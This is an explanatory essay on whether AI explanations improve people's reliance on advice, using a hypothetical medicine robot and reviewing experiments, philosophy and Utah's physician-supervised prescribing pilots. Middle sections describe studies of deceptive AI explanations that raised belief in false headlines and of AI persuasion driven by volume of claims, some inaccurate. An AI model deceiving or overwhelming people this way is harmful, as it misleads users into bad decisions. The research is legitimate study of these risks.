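An explanation can make Ana more willing to follow the robot without making her reliance any better placed. Suppose she asks about 100 tablets, and each time the robot tells her to take the tablet or leave it. It is right about 80 of them and wrong about 20. The counts in this table are invented:

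| | Advice alone | Advice with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice that Ana accepts (of 80) | 56 | 60 |
| Wrong advice that Ana rejects (of 20) | 12 | 8 |
| Good decisions (of 100) | 68 | 68 |

The reasons persuade her to accept four more pieces of right advice and four more pieces of wrong advice, so she makes as many good decisions as before. If p is the share of advice that is right, and the reasons raise her acceptance of right advice by a and of wrong advice by b, the share of good decisions changes by

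p × a − (1 − p) × b

In the table this is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0. If the robot were right 95 times in 100, the same reasons would raise her share of correct decisions by nearly four percentage points, although she would be no better at noticing its mistakes. Anything else that made her more compliant could have the same effect. To find out whether explanations help people judge advice, researchers therefore have to look at right and wrong advice separately. They may also need to weight mistakes by the harm they do, since taking a dangerous tablet is much worse than leaving out a vitamin.

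### Experiments before chatbots

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (first version 2020), by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, reports an influential experiment of this kind. Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was mostly positive or mostly negative. Others answered 20 questions from the LSAT, an American law school entrance exam. A program recommended an answer and showed a confidence level for it. For some participants, it also highlighted the words in a review that supported its answer or, on the exam, showed a short argument that one of the researchers had prepared.

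On the beer reviews, the program alone was right 84 per cent of the time and people alone 82 per cent. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88 per cent. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on the other tasks either. When the program was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the exam but more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the program's mistakes about books were obvious, so people may have learned to rely on it less.

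*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI help did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference.

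Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, an AI scored 73 per cent, and people helped by the AI scored 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, an AI scored 73 per cent, and the two together scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. If so, Ana is poorly placed to judge the robot's advice, because she knows little about the medicines she asks about.

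### Longer answers and better answers

Language models can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Given one right and one wrong answer, a model had assigned the right one a higher internal probability about 75 to 78 per cent of the time. People who read the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right answer only about 59 to 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

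The researchers then varied the length and wording of the explanations. Long explanations made people more confident than short ones, and short ones made them more confident than a bare statement of the model's confidence level. But people who read long explanations were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered their confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, people judged the model's accuracy better. Their own answers did not improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Knowing this could still help Ana, who can leave a doubtful tablet alone and call the pharmacy.

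In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of links to sources. They gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, with answers that were right half the time.

| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
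| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on right and wrong answers. People agreed with unexplained wrong answers more often than with unexplained right ones because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones.

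Whether it is better to provide explanations or sources depends on how accurate the model is. If the model were right nine times in ten and people agreed with it at the same rates, explanations alone would lead to 72 per cent correct decisions and sources alone to 69 per cent. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. But 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one, and several said that just having links made an answer more credible, so invented links might do harm.

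Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7 per cent of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3 per cent of the time when it was consistent. A bad explanation can therefore help a careful reader notice a wrong answer. If a manufacturer trained Ana's robot to write more polished explanations but not to give better advice, she would lose some of these clues.

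Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT. Nine of them took its explanations as at least partly faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, though models' explanations often are not faithful.

Explanations sometimes help people catch mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with LSAT questions in which people who saw only the AI's answer agreed with 62.5 per cent of its right answers and corrected 27.5 per cent of its wrong ones. Among people who also saw a language model's explanation, these figures were 89.2 and 47.5 per cent, and overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, up from 48.5. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60 per cent of the time, so people with explanations did better than the AI alone.

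One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains nearly everything needed to answer it. A reader can check the explanation against the question, but to check a claim about Brazil, they have to know the populations or look them up. That can't be the whole reason, because explanations on Bansal's LSAT questions made people less accurate when the program was wrong. In that study, though, a researcher had prepared a sensible argument for each wrong choice, and the flaws in a language model's argument for a wrong answer may be easier to notice. Even with the model's explanations, people failed to correct more than half of its mistakes.

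*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a newer experiment in which explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. But people rejected and corrected 40.0 per cent of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. The explanations seem to have made people follow the AI more without helping them recognise its errors, which is why right and wrong advice need to be counted separately.

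Asking people to do some of the reasoning themselves may be more effective. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which questions that prompted people to reason about a model's answer helped them notice flawed claims. It also cites studies in which systems that made people deliberate reduced overreliance, although people liked those systems less. Before telling Ana what to do, her robot could ask whether anyone has tested her allergy recently.

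### Misleading explanations

In the experiments so far, the wrong advice was mostly unintentional. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested deliberately false advice on 1,192 people in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*. Participants rated news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict, and could then change their ratings. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation of it written by GPT-3, an early language model.

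A false verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. A deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were slightly more likely to accept a deceptive explanation of it. Explanations that did not logically support the verdict were less convincing, at least for false headlines.

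Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They had not planned that comparison, and the difference may simply be because someone who already thinks a true headline is true can't raise their rating much when an honest AI agrees. Another reason to give the trivia results less weight is that an example in the paper labels "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is orange, as deceptive.

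AI systems can also persuade people over an exchange of messages. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did.

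In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had a conversation about something else, those who talked with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave about 7 pence more on average, and those who talked with an AI gave about 21 pence more.

The AI's advantage came largely from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other party had lied or made things up.

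Among people whom the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That later decline would not help Ana much, since she might take a tablet a minute after reading the argument for it. The researchers had instructed these models to persuade, whereas her robot is supposed to advise her. Still, if she asks the robot whether it is sure and gets 300 words of medical detail, the amount of detail could sway her even if the details are wrong.

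### What people mean by a robot's belief

Ana might also rely on the robot because she thinks it believes what it tells her. If she says "it thinks I'm allergic", she may mean this literally, or she may mean only that its memory contains a record of an allergy. She may also be playing along with a grandchild who treats the robot as a friend, or using the phrase to predict what the robot will do, with no opinion about whether it has a mind. Many people would say that a robot lawnmower "wants" to avoid the trees without thinking it has desires.

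Her words alone don't show which of these she means, so a researcher who counts sentences about what robots think cannot tell how many people literally believe them. One could argue that only someone who means the sentence literally ascribes a belief to the robot, because ascribing a belief to something means thinking that it has one. On that view, the lawnmower's owner has not ascribed a desire to it.

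If Ana thinks the robot believes she has an allergy the way a nurse does, she may assume that it will notice new evidence and tell her about it. She is more likely to ask when somebody last updated its record if she thinks a record is all it has. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a warning that people who attribute mental states to AI might rely on its advice too much.

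Evidence is mixed on whether people trust a machine more when they attribute a mind to it. In 2025 Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people what mental capacities a language model had, then let them revise their own decisions after seeing its advice. People who credited the model with more intelligence, such as an ability to reason and plan, took more of its advice, but those who credited it with more consciousness did not. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues studied more than 2,000 interactions and found that people trusted models more when the models seemed warm, competent, or able to understand another person's point of view. A model's perceived competence predicted how much people trusted it, but not how human it seemed to them.

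People can therefore trust a machine more without finding it more human. But these are correlations, and useful answers might lead people both to think a model is intelligent and to follow its advice. Neither study examined belief separately. To test whether attributing beliefs to a model raises trust, researchers would have to change how people think of the model while keeping its advice the same.

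### A good record or a good reason

If explanations often fail to show people when advice is wrong, Ana might do better to ignore them and go by how often the robot has been right. The philosopher Alex John London defended a similar view for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still unsure how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors had good grounds for using these drugs because patients got better. London argued that doctors should likewise not prefer a less accurate system merely because they can explain it. He would restrict each system to tasks where tests have confirmed its accuracy.

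Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argued more generally in 2018 that scientists can be justified in trusting the results of computer simulations too complicated for anyone to follow step by step, if the process that produces the results is reliable. Evidence of reliability can come from testing the program, checking that its results survive small changes in the assumptions, looking at its past successes and failures, and consulting experts. The blind test of MYCIN gave doctors this sort of evidence, since the judges never saw the program's explanations.

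But the robot's record covers many cases, and Ana is asking about one. Suppose the robot's warnings are right 99 times in 100, but a clerk has put another patient's allergy in her file. She can't discover this from the robot's record alone. If the robot tells her that she is allergic to penicillin, she can reply that she has taken penicillin many times, or ask the hospital to check the entry. She can use the reason this way without being good at medicine, because she knows something the robot doesn't.

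Other philosophers hold that institutions have a duty to explain their decisions to the people they affect, even when the decisions are usually right. Kate Vredenburgh argues that people need explanations to plan their lives and challenge mistakes. If a bank refuses someone a loan, that person needs to know whether paying off a debt would help. Someone who thinks a good track record is enough can answer that an explanation that doesn't reflect the real reasons for the refusal may lead the applicant to fix the wrong thing. That is a good argument against unreliable explanations, but the applicant still needs a true one.

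John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold machines to a double standard. People can't inspect their own brains, and they often misreport why they chose something, yet we usually accept a judge's or doctor's explanation that cites beliefs, aims and evidence. Zerilli and colleagues concluded that machines should give the same sort of explanation, and that we shouldn't normally demand an account of their inner workings.

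Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a higher standard for algorithms is sometimes justified. One reason to agree is that an explanation can be enough for a user but not for an engineer. If Ana's robot hands her the wrong tablet, "I believed it was your vitamin" may answer her question, but the engineer still has to find out whether the camera, the file or the planning program caused the mistake. An error in a shared program can also affect every robot that runs it.

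The double-standard argument is stronger against demands for complete transparency than against demands for evidence. We don't ask a nurse for a map of her brain, but she has passed exams and worked under supervision, and we know much about how people like her make mistakes, so it is not a double standard to ask for a comparable record for a robot. The record helps Ana decide how far to trust the robot's warnings in general, and the reason it gives helps her find an error in her own case.

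### Checking prescriptions in Utah

A Utah pilot program ties reliance on AI software to checks of its results. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been able to issue a patient's first prescription for acne treatment without a doctor's visit. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physicians review the software's work in three stages. They approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then check a weekly sample. The software can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

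A hospital similarly gives a new doctor more independence as evidence of good work accumulates. How much evidence 100 patients provide depends on how rare the errors are. If the software makes a serious error with probability p for each patient, and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is about 3 per cent, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients is 5 per cent, so a clean record for the first 100 would be good evidence against an error rate above 3 per cent. A clean record for 500 would lower that limit to about 0.6 per cent. An error that affected one patient in 1,000 would still have about a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in the first 500.

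The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every error. If the software gets five of 100 prescriptions wrong and its explanations persuade a physician to approve three of those five, the record will show only two errors. A physician who chose a treatment before seeing the software's choice would provide a more independent check. Comparing the software's choices with physicians' choices shows only how often they agree, so someone would have to follow up with the patients to find out whether their skin improved.

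An earlier Utah pilot lets another company's software renew existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the software can act alone, and physicians then review a random sample of about 10 per cent. Counting each class separately is sensible because success with one kind of drug may not carry over to another. Despite these precautions, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the pilot in April 2026. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026).

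The Utah Department of Commerce describes such agreements as closely monitored 12-month trials and says they are not endorsements of the technology. Even a successful trial would cover only the software and tasks physicians had checked. If the company replaced the underlying model, it would need new checks to show the old record still applied. A good record on acne creams would give Ana little reason to trust the same software about amoxicillin.
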